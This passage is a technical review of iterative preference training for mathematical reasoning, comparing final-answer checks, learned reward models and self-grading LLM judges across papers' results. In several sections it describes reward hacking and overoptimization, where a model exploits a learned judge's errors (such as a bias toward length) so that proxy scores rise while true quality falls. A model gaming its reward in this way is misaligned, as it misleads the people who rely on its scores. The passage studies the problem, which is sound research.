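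| Training | GSM8K (%) | MATH (%) | ARC-Challenge (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 12.5 | 77.8 |
| Iterative RPO, round 1 | 73.1 | 17.7 | 84.8 |
| Round 2 | 78.0 | 19.9 | 86.2 |
| Round 3 | 81.1 | 20.8 | 86.7 |
| Round 4 | 81.6 | – | – |
| Fine-tuning on right solutions only | 65.2 | 16.8 | 79.8 |
| Plain DPO | 61.8 | 12.4 | 82.8 |
| Plain DPO after fine-tuning on right solutions | 60.3 | 10.5 | 83.5 |

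On GSM8K the successive gains were 17.5, 4.9, 3.1 and 0.5 points. The last gain is about seven test problems, so the fourth round may have added nothing. On MATH the gains were 5.2, 2.2 and 0.9 points. Scores on all three datasets levelled off, but none fell in any round. Pang and colleagues think reusing the same training problems limits how far the scores can rise.

Training raised GSM8K accuracy by 26.0 points with single answers but by only 18.0 points with majority voting. Before any training, a vote over 32 samples already scored 70.7%, close to the single-answer score after the first round. After the fourth round, the vote scored 88.7%. On MATH, the vote score rose from 18.8% to 29.1%, a slightly larger gain than with single answers.

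### What the controls separate

Fine-tuning on the right solutions alone, which corresponds to one round of STaR, gave 65.2% on GSM8K. Iterative RPO used the same right solutions together with wrong ones and reached 73.1% in one round. Fine-tuning on right solutions also raised the log-probability of wrong ones to almost the same level, presumably because the two share much of their text. Iterative RPO's full loss raised the log-probability of right solutions and lowered that of wrong ones, which may explain its higher accuracy.

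Without the NLL term, training on wrong solutions did not help in mathematics. Plain DPO scored 61.8% on GSM8K, while fine-tuning on right solutions alone scored 65.2%. Applying plain DPO after that fine-tuning lowered the GSM8K score to 60.3% and the MATH score from 16.8% to 10.5%, which is below the untrained model's. The damage evidently depends on the task, since plain DPO improved the fine-tuned model by 3.7 points on ARC-Challenge.

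Another control tests whether a second round helps only because it adds training pairs. Doubling $K$ in the first round raised GSM8K accuracy from 73.1% to 74.8%, while a second round raised it to 78.0%. Doubling $K$ for STaR raised its accuracy from 65.2% to 66.9%. Pang and colleagues conclude that the gain comes from updating the model between rounds. The control is a little too weak to establish this, because doubling $K$ creates more pairs without necessarily creating more solutions. A second round also brings new samples, a new reference model and more gradient steps. Singh and colleagues tested the effect of fresh data more closely by running a single round with three times as many samples. This also did worse than running more rounds, though by a smaller margin.

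### Why right solutions lose probability

In Pang and colleagues' runs on GSM8K, plain DPO made the chosen solutions less probable as training went on, as in update A. On MATH and ARC-Challenge, it barely raised their probability. With the NLL term, their probability rose on all three datasets. DPO's tendency to make chosen responses less probable is called likelihood or probability displacement, and *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven papers that report it.

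The DPO loss partly explains this. Suppose a right and a wrong solution share their first five lines and diverge in the sixth. The shared lines contribute the same log-ratio to both sides of the margin and cancel, so the DPO loss does not directly constrain their probability. Training that lowers the probability of the wrong sixth line can also lower theirs. The NLL term counteracts this because it covers every token of the right solution, including the shared ones.

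Researchers have proposed several other causes. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) lists close similarity between the two responses, the state of the model before DPO, and too many training examples for the model's capacity. It describes similarity as the cause with the strongest evidence. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) points to the logarithm, which changes faster at low probabilities, so the rejected response influences the loss more as it becomes less likely. If both responses lose probability, other responses must gain it, and in mathematics those are solutions that the check may never have scored.

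Newer models show a similar pattern. In *Surgical Post-Training* (2026), the implicit reward of the chosen solutions stopped growing in the later stages of DPO training, while that of the rejected ones dropped steeply. The paper argues that ranking is a poor objective for problems whose answers are simply right or wrong, because the model has to produce the right solution, not just rank it above a wrong one.

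But an NLL term doesn't always make the chosen response more probable. Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, trained Qwen3.5-4B with a length-normalized version of DPO plus an NLL term of weight 0.5. The chosen responses stayed about as probable as before, and over 96% of the margin came from making the rejected ones less probable. The model kept its accuracy on one structured task, extracting fields from financial filings, but lost 30 points on another, which required a bare category label, so keeping the chosen responses stable doesn't protect all of the model's other abilities. The training preferences were easy, synthetic and outside mathematics, and Yuan ran no comparison without the NLL term, so the study can't show how much the term contributed.

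### The dispute over the NLL term

Pang and colleagues call the NLL term crucial, but a few months later Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*, found that it made their models worse. Their models solve problems over several turns. The model writes reasoning and Python code, an interpreter runs the code and returns the output, and the model continues. The judge again checks the final answer. The DPO loss covers only the tokens the model wrote, not the interpreter's output.

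Their main experiment used Gemma-1.1-it-7B, an open Google model. They first fine-tuned it for three epochs on 510,000 tool-using solutions, then ran three rounds of DPO. They also tried the NLL term in a single round on a model fine-tuned for only 100 steps, enough to learn to call Python.

| Fine-tuning before DPO | Rounds | Dataset | Before DPO (%) | DPO without NLL (%) | DPO with NLL (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
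| Three epochs | 3 | GSM8K | 77.5 | 83.9 | 81.7 |
| Three epochs | 3 | MATH | 46.1 | 51.2 | 49.5 |
| 100 steps | 1 | GSM8K | 50.8 | 57.8 | 61.0 |
| 100 steps | 1 | MATH | 23.7 | 27.9 | 30.1 |

Xiong and colleagues conclude that the NLL term helps when the starting model is badly underfitted, meaning it has had little training on this kind of problem. This would reconcile the two papers, since Llama-2-70B-chat had no fine-tuning on GSM8K or MATH beforehand. For a well-trained model, they think the term makes the model concentrate on too few solutions. In the third round, right solutions had an average log-probability of −126 with the term and −166 without it. But the term raises the probability of right solutions by design, so these figures alone don't show that variety suffered. Another test gives better evidence that variety mattered. They normally drew a third of each problem's samples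 from the previous round's model. When they drew all of them from the current model, MATH accuracy stopped improving in the third round and ended at 49.5%.

Underfitting probably isn't the whole explanation, because the NLL term also helped a model that Pang and colleagues had already fine-tuned on right solutions. That model scored 73.1% on GSM8K with the term and 60.3% without it. However, their fine-tuning was much lighter than three epochs on half a million solutions, and it used the model's own text.

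The comparisons also differ in their number of rounds. Xiong and colleagues found that the term helped in a one-round test but hurt in a three-round test, where the best model came from the second round. Pang and colleagues' comparisons with plain DPO all cover a single round. The term could therefore help early and hurt later, whatever the starting model. Pang and colleagues' models did keep gaining accuracy with the term for four rounds, but they never tested removing it after the first.

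Learning rates may matter just as much. In preliminary runs at $10^{-6}$, Xiong and colleagues saw reasoning ability collapse after a few steps of DPO. At $4 \times 10^{-7}$ it improved. Pang and colleagues used $7 \times 10^{-7}$, between the two. The gradient of the DPO loss is proportional to

$$\frac{\nabla M_\theta(s_w \mid x)}{M_\theta(s_w \mid x)} - \frac{\nabla M_\theta(s_l \mid x)}{M_\theta(s_l \mid x)},$$

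and Xiong and colleagues argue that the second fraction takes over once the wrong solution has become much less probable than the right one. From then on, training mostly unlearns wrong solutions. Small steps delay this, and so do fresh samples from the current model, because both solutions then start out reasonably probable. If this is correct, the NLL term and a lower learning rate are partly two remedies for the same problem, and a model with one may not need the other. Comparing both losses at several learning rates, on one model, would be a direct test.

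The two papers do agree that wrong solutions are useful. Across four base models, Xiong and colleagues' version of DPO, which has no NLL term, beat fine-tuning on right solutions alone by 2.1 to 4.7 points on GSM8K and 1.7 to 3.9 on MATH. Their results also support updating the reference model every round. When they kept the starting model as the reference throughout, Gemma reached only 79.9% on GSM8K and 48.0% on MATH, because every later round still penalized it for moving away from the starting point. They suspect that this penalty is less useful in mathematics than in chat, where the reward is less accurate.

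### Six rounds on Qwen2.5-Math-7B

Tu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Reasoning with Iterative DPO*, ran more rounds on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a newer model that was already strong at mathematics. They trained on about 8,000 of the harder MATH problems, used the final-answer check to form pairs, and used the DPO loss without an NLL term. They measured the average score on five benchmarks: MATH-500, Minerva Math, OlympiadBench, and the American competitions AMC23 and AIME24.

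The average rose from 32.0 before training to 44.5 after three rounds, which was most of the run's total improvement. Because performance had nearly converged by then, Tu and colleagues raised the sampling temperature to get more varied solutions. They also ran a comparison with the temperature kept at 0.7.

| Round | Average, temperature fixed at 0.7 | Temperature in the other run | Average in the other run |
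|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 44.5 | 0.7 | 44.5 |
| 4 | 44.6 | 1.0 | 44.7 |
| 5 | 44.3 | 1.0 | 46.5 |
| 6 | 46.2 | 1.2 | 48.2 |
| 7 | 45.5 | 1.2 | 47.6 |

From the fifth round on, the higher-temperature run was about 2 points ahead. Both runs used the same judge and problems, so the gap fits the idea that a lack of varied samples was holding back the later rounds. Both averages fell in the seventh round, by 0.7 and 0.6 points.

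These differences are hard to interpret because two of the test sets are small. AIME24 has 30 problems and AMC23 has 40, so a single problem changes the benchmark's score by 3.3 or 2.5 points and the five-benchmark average by 0.7 or 0.5. With one greedy answer per problem, these two sets alone give the average a standard error of about 2.2 points. Comparing two models on the same problems reduces the error somewhat. Still, the fixed-temperature run rose by 1.9 points in the sixth round without any change to the procedure, which is nearly as much as the apparent effect of temperature. The three successive rounds that show a lead also aren't independent evidence, because each model continues from the one before.

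Tu and colleagues compare the sixth-round average of 48.2 with online reinforcement learning, which alternates between sampling and updating in much smaller steps. Three such models, trained from the same base model on about the same number of MATH problems with a check as the reward, scored 46.9 (SimpleRL-Zero), 47.7 (PURE-VR) and 48.7 (SimpleRL-Zoo). A fourth model, trained with the GRPO algorithm, scored 43.7. The six rounds of DPO also used less compute, taking about a day on four GPUs, compared with a day and a half on 32 for SimpleRL-Zero.

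The DPO model compares less favourably with the three reinforcement learning models when the two small sets are excluded. On AMC23, it scored 67.5% and they scored 57.5% to 60.0%, a difference of three or four problems. On MATH-500, it scored 74.8% and they scored 78.0% to 80.4%. Averaged over the three larger benchmarks, DPO scored 49.0, about level with SimpleRL-Zero at 49.2 but well behind PURE-VR at 52.8 and SimpleRL-Zoo at 53.0. Its overall average of 48.2 is also slightly optimistic, because it comes from the sixth round, which was the best of those reported on these benchmarks. The evidence supports large gains over the base model with little compute, but parity with reinforcement learning is doubtful.

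The run is also relevant to the NLL dispute, because plain DPO, which lacks the NLL term, improved this model by 12.5 points in three rounds. Qwen2.5-Math-7B had already been trained on a great deal of mathematics, so the result agrees with Xiong and colleagues' view that a well-prepared model does not need the term. In a one-round experiment that also compared judges, training on pairs from the answer check raised Qwen2.5-7B's average on four benchmarks from 56.7 to 63.0, but raised the weaker Llama-3.1-8B's only from 25.4 to 25.7. Tu and colleagues did not test whether an NLL term would have helped the Llama model.

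### A rerun in 2026

In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) reran DPO-R1, an iterative DPO recipe that also judges solutions by their answers, on three newer models: Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. They varied the number of samples per problem and averaged scores over five mathematics benchmarks. Qwen3-4B had little room to improve. With two samples per problem, its average rose from 55.2 to about 56.7, while its MATH-500 score fell from 84.6% to 84.2%.

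Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained more, from 17.9 to 21.7 with two samples per problem. Going from two samples to 16 tripled the number of training pairs, from 5,246 to 16,241, but the average fell a point to 20.7. The standard deviations were 0.5 and 0.3, so the drop is small but probably real. Xiong and colleagues had found that going from 6 to 12 samples raised Gemma's MATH score from 49.2% to 51.2%, though going to 30 added nothing. The results may differ because they removed solutions in which the code failed but the model still gave the right answer.

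Rao and colleagues attribute the decline to false positives, which are more common among solutions that pass the check only after many failed attempts. They also give a reason that would apply even if every accepted solution were valid. To raise the chance of success on a problem from $1/N$ to $\eta$, the new model must differ from the old one by a KL divergence of at least roughly

$$\eta \log N - H(\eta),$$

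where $H(\eta)$ is the entropy of an event with probability $\eta$. For a target of 90%, the exact minimum is 0.37 when the model already succeeds half the time and 2.18 when it succeeds once in 16 tries. Problems that only a large sample can solve thus demand much bigger changes to the model, which may make training less stable. Taking more samples adds false positives and hard-to-learn solutions at the same time, so the falling average is compatible with either explanation.

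## The view that an exact check prevents the decline seen under learned judges

Accuracy levelled off in Pang and colleagues' runs but never fell. Training against a learned reward model often lowers the gold reward while the proxy reward keeps rising. One explanation is that a model can exploit a learned judge's errors but can't exploit a comparison with an answer key. If so, self-training under a final-answer check should plateau without declining, while the same loop under a learned judge should eventually make the model worse.

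### The rise and fall of gold reward

Gao and colleagues measured the decline using a 6-billion-parameter reward model's scores as the gold reward, because having people score every response would have cost too much. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they used the labels to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against each proxy.

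They optimized in two ways. Best-of-$n$ sampling draws $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, without changing the model. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm, updates the model in small steps. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model, and set that model's gold reward to 0. The gold reward then followed

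$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d),$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted separately for each method and proxy.

Both curves rise and then fall. For best-of-$n$, the peak is at $d = a/2b$, and the gain falls to zero at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at $d^* = e^{a/b-1}$, with height $b\,d^*$, and the gain falls to zero at $e\,d^*$, where the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak. Beyond that point, the model is worse than before training.

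The reinforcement learning formula probably fails very close to the starting point, where its slope is infinite. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it still held when they tested it up to $n = 60{,}000$.

Larger proxies had a smaller $b$, so the gold reward peaked later and higher. More labels also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A KL divergence penalty worked like early stopping. It limited how far the model moved but did not improve the gold reward at any given distance.

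Gao and colleagues attribute $a$ and $b$ to different kinds of error. Suppose the proxy equals the gold reward $X$ plus independent noise $Z$. Selecting for a high proxy score then partly selects for noise, so the gold reward rises more slowly than the proxy, by a factor of

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}.$$

If the true score and the proxy's noise are independent and normally distributed, the expected true score still rises as the model is optimized against the proxy, so this sort of noise can't produce a decline. A decline needs errors that grow as the model moves away from the proxy's training data. For example, Gao and colleagues note that if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping. They think errors like this account for most of $b$, the coefficient that governs the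 decline.

The same pattern appears in other setups. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) reports that optimizing against a fixed learned reward model improves true performance at first, but that performance often declines later. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement learning formula to DPO and related methods, using win rates judged by GPT-4 as the gold reward. The formula had half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence, though a quadratic in $d$ did about as well. Overoptimization therefore doesn't require a separate reward model. This complicates the view that an exact check prevents it, because iterative RPO also uses a DPO loss.

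### Retraining the reward model between rounds

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the proxy stays fixed while the language model moves away from it. Working in rounds makes it possible to label the current model's responses and train a new proxy each time. Gao and colleagues worked out what this should achieve. Suppose the model covers a total distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, each with a fresh proxy. If $a$ and $b$ stay the same and the distances add up, the final gold reward is

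$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\left(a - b \log \frac{d}{k}\right) = d\,(a - b \log d + b \log k).$$

Retraining thus adds $b\,d \log k$. The assumptions behind this result are strong. They imply that the peak over $d$ moves $k$ times further out and becomes $k$ times higher, so a fourth round would add as much to the peak as the first. Gao and colleagues expected the result to break down beyond some number of rounds.

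Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They trained a 410-million-parameter language model on general instructions, with proxies of 70 or 160 million parameters and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. In each round they collected preferences on 1,000 instructions, trained a new proxy and ran 6,000 steps of PPO. They repeated most configurations with eight random seeds.

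In the first round, the gold score collapsed once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats, and eventually fell below zero. After four rounds, models restarted each round from the original fine-tuned model kept a positive gold score even at large KL distances. Training each proxy on the preferences from all rounds so far gave the best results. The gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed each round, but some overoptimization remained after the fourth, and most methods gained less after the third. These smaller gains don't match the prediction of equal gains, although restarting also breaks the assumption that distances add up.

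Continuing from the previous round's model worked much worse. The model overoptimized again in the second round, and its mean gold score never rose above zero in the third or fourth. Wolf and colleagues attribute the lack of recovery to falling entropy, meaning the model's outputs had become less varied. Starting each round partway between the previous round's starting and final models produced steady improvement on average, but the runs that had overoptimized most still didn't recover.

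Iterative RPO also continues from the latest model, and its accuracy rose in every round. The contrast favours the exact check, but it isn't a controlled comparison. Pang and colleagues' model was about 170 times larger, they used a different loss, and they used accuracy on held-out problems to decide when to stop each round.

### ReST on translation

The original ReST, which Gulcehre and colleagues applied to translation, is closer in form to ReST-EM. According to *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), ReST first fine-tunes a model on example translations, then adds the model's own outputs to the dataset and scores them with a learned reward function. It fine-tunes on the outputs above a score threshold and repeats this with higher thresholds. Unlike ReST-EM, it continues fine-tuning from the previous model.

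*Exploring Advanced Large Language Models with LLMsuite* (2024) reports that ReST significantly improved translation on the IWSLT 2014 and WMT 2020 benchmarks, according to both automated metrics and human evaluation. The learned reward therefore did not push quality below its starting level. But an overall improvement doesn't show whether human ratings rose along with the reward as the threshold increased. Quality could have peaked at an early threshold, then declined, and still finished higher than it started.

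### Models that grade their own responses

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) used the model they were training as its own judge. They fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on human-written responses and on examples of grading. In each round, the model wrote four responses to each new prompt and graded each response three times on a five-point scale. The highest- and lowest-scoring responses formed a preference pair for DPO.

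They call the fine-tuned starting model iteration 1, so their three iterations include only two rounds of self-training.

| Measure | Before self-training | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 win rate against GPT-4 Turbo (%) | 9.9 | 15.4 | 20.4 |
| Judge's agreement with human preferences (%) | 78.7 | 80.4 | 81.7 |
| MT-Bench mathematics, code and reasoning (out of 10) | 3.83 | 4.05 | 4.17 |
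| GSM8K (%) | 60.3 | 59.3 | 57.7 |
| ARC-Challenge (%) | 57.5 | 54.5 | 53.1 |

AlpacaEval 2 uses GPT-4 to compare two models' responses to 805 prompts. GPT-4 also grades MT-Bench, which covers multi-turn conversations. The win rate on AlpacaEval 2 roughly doubled, and the researchers' own blind comparison of responses to 50 prompts showed a similar trend. Responses also became more than twice as long. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that length may have contributed to the higher win rates, and they leave open whether reward hacking can occur in their setup.

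GSM8K accuracy fell by 2.6 points over the two rounds, or about 34 test problems. That drop alone could be noise, but scores on ARC-Challenge and two other benchmarks also fell. The drop is weak evidence that the judge misjudged mathematics, because the training prompts imitated Open Assistant, a collection of general user requests, so the judge probably graded little mathematics. Yuan and colleagues think that training on prompts unrelated to a benchmark may lower the model's score on it. Singh and colleagues saw a similar loss with an exact judge, when training on APPS lowered scores on HumanEval.

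*Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) states more broadly that self-rewarding methods do poorly in mathematics. It cites Yuan and colleagues for this, so the claim is not independent evidence.

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for four rounds. It added a meta-judge, the same model prompted to compare two of its own gradings, and trained the judge on the preferred gradings. To keep responses from growing longer, it chose the shortest response among those with nearly the highest score. A Self-Rewarding baseline used the same length control without the meta-judge. The AlpacaEval 2 win rates here are corrected for length. Arena-Hard uses harder prompts, and GPT-4 grades the responses there too.

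| Round | AlpacaEval 2, Self-Rewarding (%) | AlpacaEval 2, Meta-Rewarding (%) | Arena-Hard, Self-Rewarding (%) | Arena-Hard, Meta-Rewarding (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 25.5 | 25.5 | 24.2 | 24.2 |
| 1 | 26.9 | 27.9 | 23.2 | 25.1 |
| 2 | 30.4 | 32.7 | 26.3 | 27.4 |
| 3 | 34.9 | 35.5 | 28.2 | 27.6 |
| 4 | 35.5 | 39.4 | 27.3 | 29.1 |

The Self-Rewarding baseline seems to have reached a plateau by the fourth round. Its Arena-Hard score fell by 0.9 points, but the 95% confidence interval is about two points either way, so the drop could be noise. Meta-Rewarding was still improving when the run ended, but it improved only slightly on the original model in AlpacaEval's mathematics category.

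The judge did become less reliable in one respect, as it gave higher scores to answers that had not improved. The mean score for responses from the original Llama model rose from 4.1 to over 4.7 out of 5 after two rounds of judge training. After one round, the meta-judge preferred the higher of two differing scores 98% of the time, up from 63%. The researchers trained the judge only in the first two rounds. Inflated scores don't necessarily spoil the preference pairs, since DPO needs only a ranking, but they make responses harder to tell apart.

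*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* also tested an external reward model, Starling-RM-34B, for one round. The win rate fell slightly, from 25.5% to 24.6%, perhaps because this reward model favours long responses. One round is not enough to tell a small decline from noise.

These experiments show a clear decline only when training optimizes a model heavily against a fixed reward model, or when a later round starts from a model that has already overoptimized. The runs with LLM judges stopped after two or four rounds, while judged quality was flat or still rising. Best-of-30 sampling corresponds to a KL divergence of $\log 30 - 29/30$, or about 2.4 nats, while the first-round collapse in Wolf and colleagues' experiments came at around 200 nats. Gao and colleagues warn that KL divergence isn't comparable between optimization methods, but the gap is so large that a few rounds of sampling and filtering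 may be too few to reach the decline.

### Why an exact check might be different

The runs are inconclusive, so the case for the check depends heavily on theory. Its first premise is that the check measures the goal itself. If the goal is a correct final answer and the reference answer is right, proxy and gold reward are equal for every solution. They stay equal however far the model moves from its starting point, because comparing an answer with a key does not rely on training data that new solutions might fall outside. The kind of error that Gao and colleagues blame for the decline therefore cannot arise. This premise does not cover false positives, where invalid reasoning reaches the correct answer, and these matter if the goal includes valid reasoning.

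The second premise is that a binary reward offers nothing more to gain once the model always solves a problem. The objective behind DPO shows why. Its best model is proportional to $M_{\text{ref}}(s \mid x)\exp(r(x,s)/\beta)$, so if the reference model solves a problem with probability $p$, the best model solves it with probability

$$\frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}.$$

Lowering $\beta$ strengthens the optimization and moves the success rate toward 1. All correct solutions have the same reward, so their probabilities relative to each other don't change. In the limit, the best model is the reference model with the wrong solutions removed, which is also the target of the E-step in ReST-EM. The KL divergence of this model from the reference is $-\log p$, or about 3 nats for a problem that the reference model solves 5% of the time. Optimizing harder can't move the best model any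 further from the reference.

A graded reward has no such stopping point. Suppose a learned reward model gives two correct solutions scores of 0.9 and 0.8. At $\beta = 0.1$, optimization raises the odds of the first relative to the second by a factor of 2.7. At $\beta = 0.01$, the factor is about 22,000. As $\beta$ approaches 0, all the probability goes to the highest-scoring solution, which may rank first because of a scoring error.

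ReST's rising threshold has a similar effect. Each increase restricts training to higher-scoring outputs, and Wolf and colleagues cite earlier work showing that reward models are poorly calibrated at high scores. Singh and colleagues point out that with a binary reward, every threshold between 0 and 1 selects the same solutions.

If both premises hold, accuracy on the training problems should rise and then stay flat. Expecting the same on test problems also requires assuming that learning to solve the training problems doesn't make the model worse at others. The check doesn't guarantee this. Gao and colleagues note that overfitting can count as a special case of Goodhart's law (a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure), with the score on a finite set of examples as the proxy. In that sense, the score on 7,473 training problems is a proxy for mathematical ability even if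 the check is perfect.

DPO fits an implicit reward that may be wrong even when all the labels are right. Repeated rounds offer some protection against this. If the implicit reward makes some type of wrong solution more probable, such solutions should appear in the next round's samples, where the check rejects them and DPO trains against them. A learned judge that mistook these solutions for correct ones would accept them, and training would reinforce the error.

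DeepSeek-AI, a Chinese AI company, chose rule-based rewards for much the same reason. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains that "neural reward models are susceptible to reward hacking during large-scale reinforcement learning", and that retraining them takes substantial computation and complicates the process. The company therefore avoided neural reward models on reasoning tasks, including models that grade individual steps. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the version trained only by reinforcement learning, received one reward for a correct answer and another for the required format. Its accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps.

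DeepSeek-AI used learned reward models for general requests with no answer key when it trained the later DeepSeek-R1. It included preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the second reinforcement learning stage, because it found that more steps with them could lead to reward hacking.

DeepSeek-AI's choice to train for 10,400 steps with rules and 400 with a learned judge shows how much more it trusted the rules, but the tasks also differed. DeepSeek-R1-Zero made only 1.6 passes through its training questions, so it had less opportunity to overfit than a model that sees the same problems in every round. Its results show that a long run with an exact check can keep improving, but not how training with a learned judge would have gone on the same problems.

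### How solved problems drop out

The second premise has a practical consequence for methods that compare right and wrong solutions. A problem yields preference pairs only if its samples include at least one of each. If the model solves the problem with probability $p$, all $N$ independent samples are right with probability $p^N$ and all are wrong with probability $(1-p)^N$. The chance of a mixed set is therefore

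$$1 - p^N - (1-p)^N.$$

| Success rate $p$ | Chance that 30 samples are mixed |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.26 |
| 0.05 | 0.79 |
| 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.90 | 0.96 |
| 0.98 | 0.45 |
| 0.995 | 0.14 |
| 0.999 | 0.03 |

The chance of getting any pairs stays high until the model has almost mastered the problem, then drops quickly. For $p$ very close to 1 it is roughly $N(1-p)$, so halving the failure rate halves the chance. Training on solved problems therefore fades out automatically.

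The same formula applies to GRPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1. GRPO samples a group of solutions to each question and gives each one an advantage,

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)},$$

which sets how strongly training raises or lowers its probability. If all the solutions are right, or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the group provides no reward signal. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, calls this advantage collapse. With groups of 16, as DeepSeek-AI used, a question with a 98% success rate has only a 28% chance of a mixed group.

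Pang and colleagues saw the supply of pairs shrink in this way on ARC-Challenge. They drew 30 solutions per question and formed up to 20 pairs, which gave about 20,000 pairs in the first round, 11,000 in the second and 5,000 in the third. They attribute the fall to a lack of wrong solutions. At 20 pairs per question, the final 5,000 could have come from as few as 250 of the 7,700 training questions. The count fell even though they had raised the sampling temperature for the third round, as they did on GSM8K.

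The models that generated these pairs had test error rates of 22.2%, 15.2% and 13.8%. From the first round to the third, the number of pairs fell by 75% but the test error rate fell by only 38%. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the test set contains only the harder questions while the training set also includes easier ones. Still, they suggest that the supply of useful mistakes on the training questions was running out while the model still had plenty to learn. A shortage of pairs could explain why gains stop, but not why accuracy would fall.

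A lack of pairs doesn't explain the plateaus in mathematics, however. On GSM8K and MATH, the number of pairs stayed roughly constant from round to round, and gains shrank anyway. The human-written solutions helped maintain the supply on GSM8K, because a problem then needs only one wrong sample to form a pair, which has probability $1-p^N$. Pang and colleagues also capped the number of pairs there at about 60,000, so the count could hide some decline in supply. Still, at ten pairs per problem, even 55,000 pairs require at least 5,500 problems with a wrong solution. Some of the later pairs may have been less useful, since wrong solutions sampled at a high temperature can contain mistakes that the model would rarely make otherwise.

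A graded judge can keep producing preference pairs after the model has solved a problem. If 30 correct solutions all receive slightly different scores, the highest and lowest still form a pair. Since both are correct, the preference must come from something else, such as clarity, style or length. Training on that pair may improve the model, if the chosen solution is easier to follow, or it may amplify an error in the judge. Yuan and colleagues discarded a pair only when the two scores were equal. The number of pairs rose from 3,964 in the first round to 6,942 in the second, though this also depends on how many prompts each round used.

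A graded judge can also provide too little training signal. In the Meta-Rewarding experiment, scores clustered near the maximum of 5 and ties became a problem, so the researchers averaged 11 gradings per response to break them. But the scores had risen partly because the judge became more generous. Under a final-answer check, solutions to a training problem all receive a reward of 1 only if they all match the reference answer.

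### Reversals under exact checks

Performance has also fallen under exact checks, as it did in Singh and colleagues' second round on APPS. Xiong and colleagues' model, when trained with a negative log-likelihood (NLL) term, peaked in the second of three rounds.

Verma gives further examples from reinforcement learning with rewards computed by a program. In one run, the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. In another, a search agent's entropy collapsed at step 30. Verma also reports that plain GRPO, the baseline for an improved version called DAPO, collapsed in work on competition mathematics.

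A reward computed by a program doesn't necessarily measure the goal exactly. Some of Verma's rewards combined several components, and a model can raise such a total without getting more answers right. Verma dealt with this by making the other rewards depend on correctness, which fits the view that problems start when the reward no longer matches the goal. But rewarding the answer alone is evidently not enough to keep training stable, since an agent trained only on F1, a score for overlap with the reference answer, collapsed while one trained with several rewards did not.

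The view therefore has to be narrower than "accuracy never falls under an exact check", because a model can overfit, lose variety or take destructive update steps even when every verdict is correct. The check can only ensure that a fall in accuracy on the training problems shows up in the reward, and false positives or errors in the answer key can still hide such a fall.

An exact check also makes a fall in accuracy on new problems easier to detect. In mathematics, the check works on any problem with a known answer, so if accuracy on held-out problems starts to fall, the trainer can see this at once and stop or return to an earlier model. Some of the stability in the results of Singh and colleagues and of Pang and colleagues may come from stopping in this way. A learned judge provides no equally reliable signal for when to stop. On new instructions, such as the 2,000 that Wolf and colleagues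 used for evaluation, a learned reward model's scores can keep rising while the real quality of the responses falls, so someone watching only the scores would see steady progress.

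## The view that rounds level off for reasons unrelated to the judge

Accuracy tends to stop rising within a few rounds, whether the judge is a final-answer check, a learned reward model or an LLM. This may be because every run starts from a pretrained model with limited knowledge, most runs reuse the same training problems, and training on a model's own samples tends to make later samples more alike. If so, a better judge might raise accuracy but would not prevent the plateau.

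An argument from information theory supports this view. According to the data-processing inequality, processing data cannot add information to it. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) points out that this seems to rule out a model improving by training on its own output without outside feedback. A final-answer check does bring in outside information from the answer key. But if every round uses the same 7,473 GSM8K problems, the key contains the same information in the tenth round as in the first. The argument implies a ceiling, but not how high it is or how soon a model reaches it.

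### Sharpening

Huang and colleagues explain self-improvement as making existing knowledge easier to access. A language model can easily compute the probability of any given response, but finding its most probable response is NP-hard in the worst case, so no efficient general method is known. Sharpening trains the model to put more probability on responses it already scores highly. In their main analysis, a response's score is its log-probability under the model.

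Let $M_0$ be the starting model and $s^*(x)$ its most probable response to prompt $x$. A model $M$ is $(\epsilon,\delta)$-sharpened if

$$\Pr_x\big[M(s^*(x) \mid x) \geq 1-\delta\big] \geq 1-\epsilon.$$

With $\epsilon = 0.05$ and $\delta = 0.1$, for example, the model must give $s^*(x)$ a probability of at least 90% on at least 95% of prompts.

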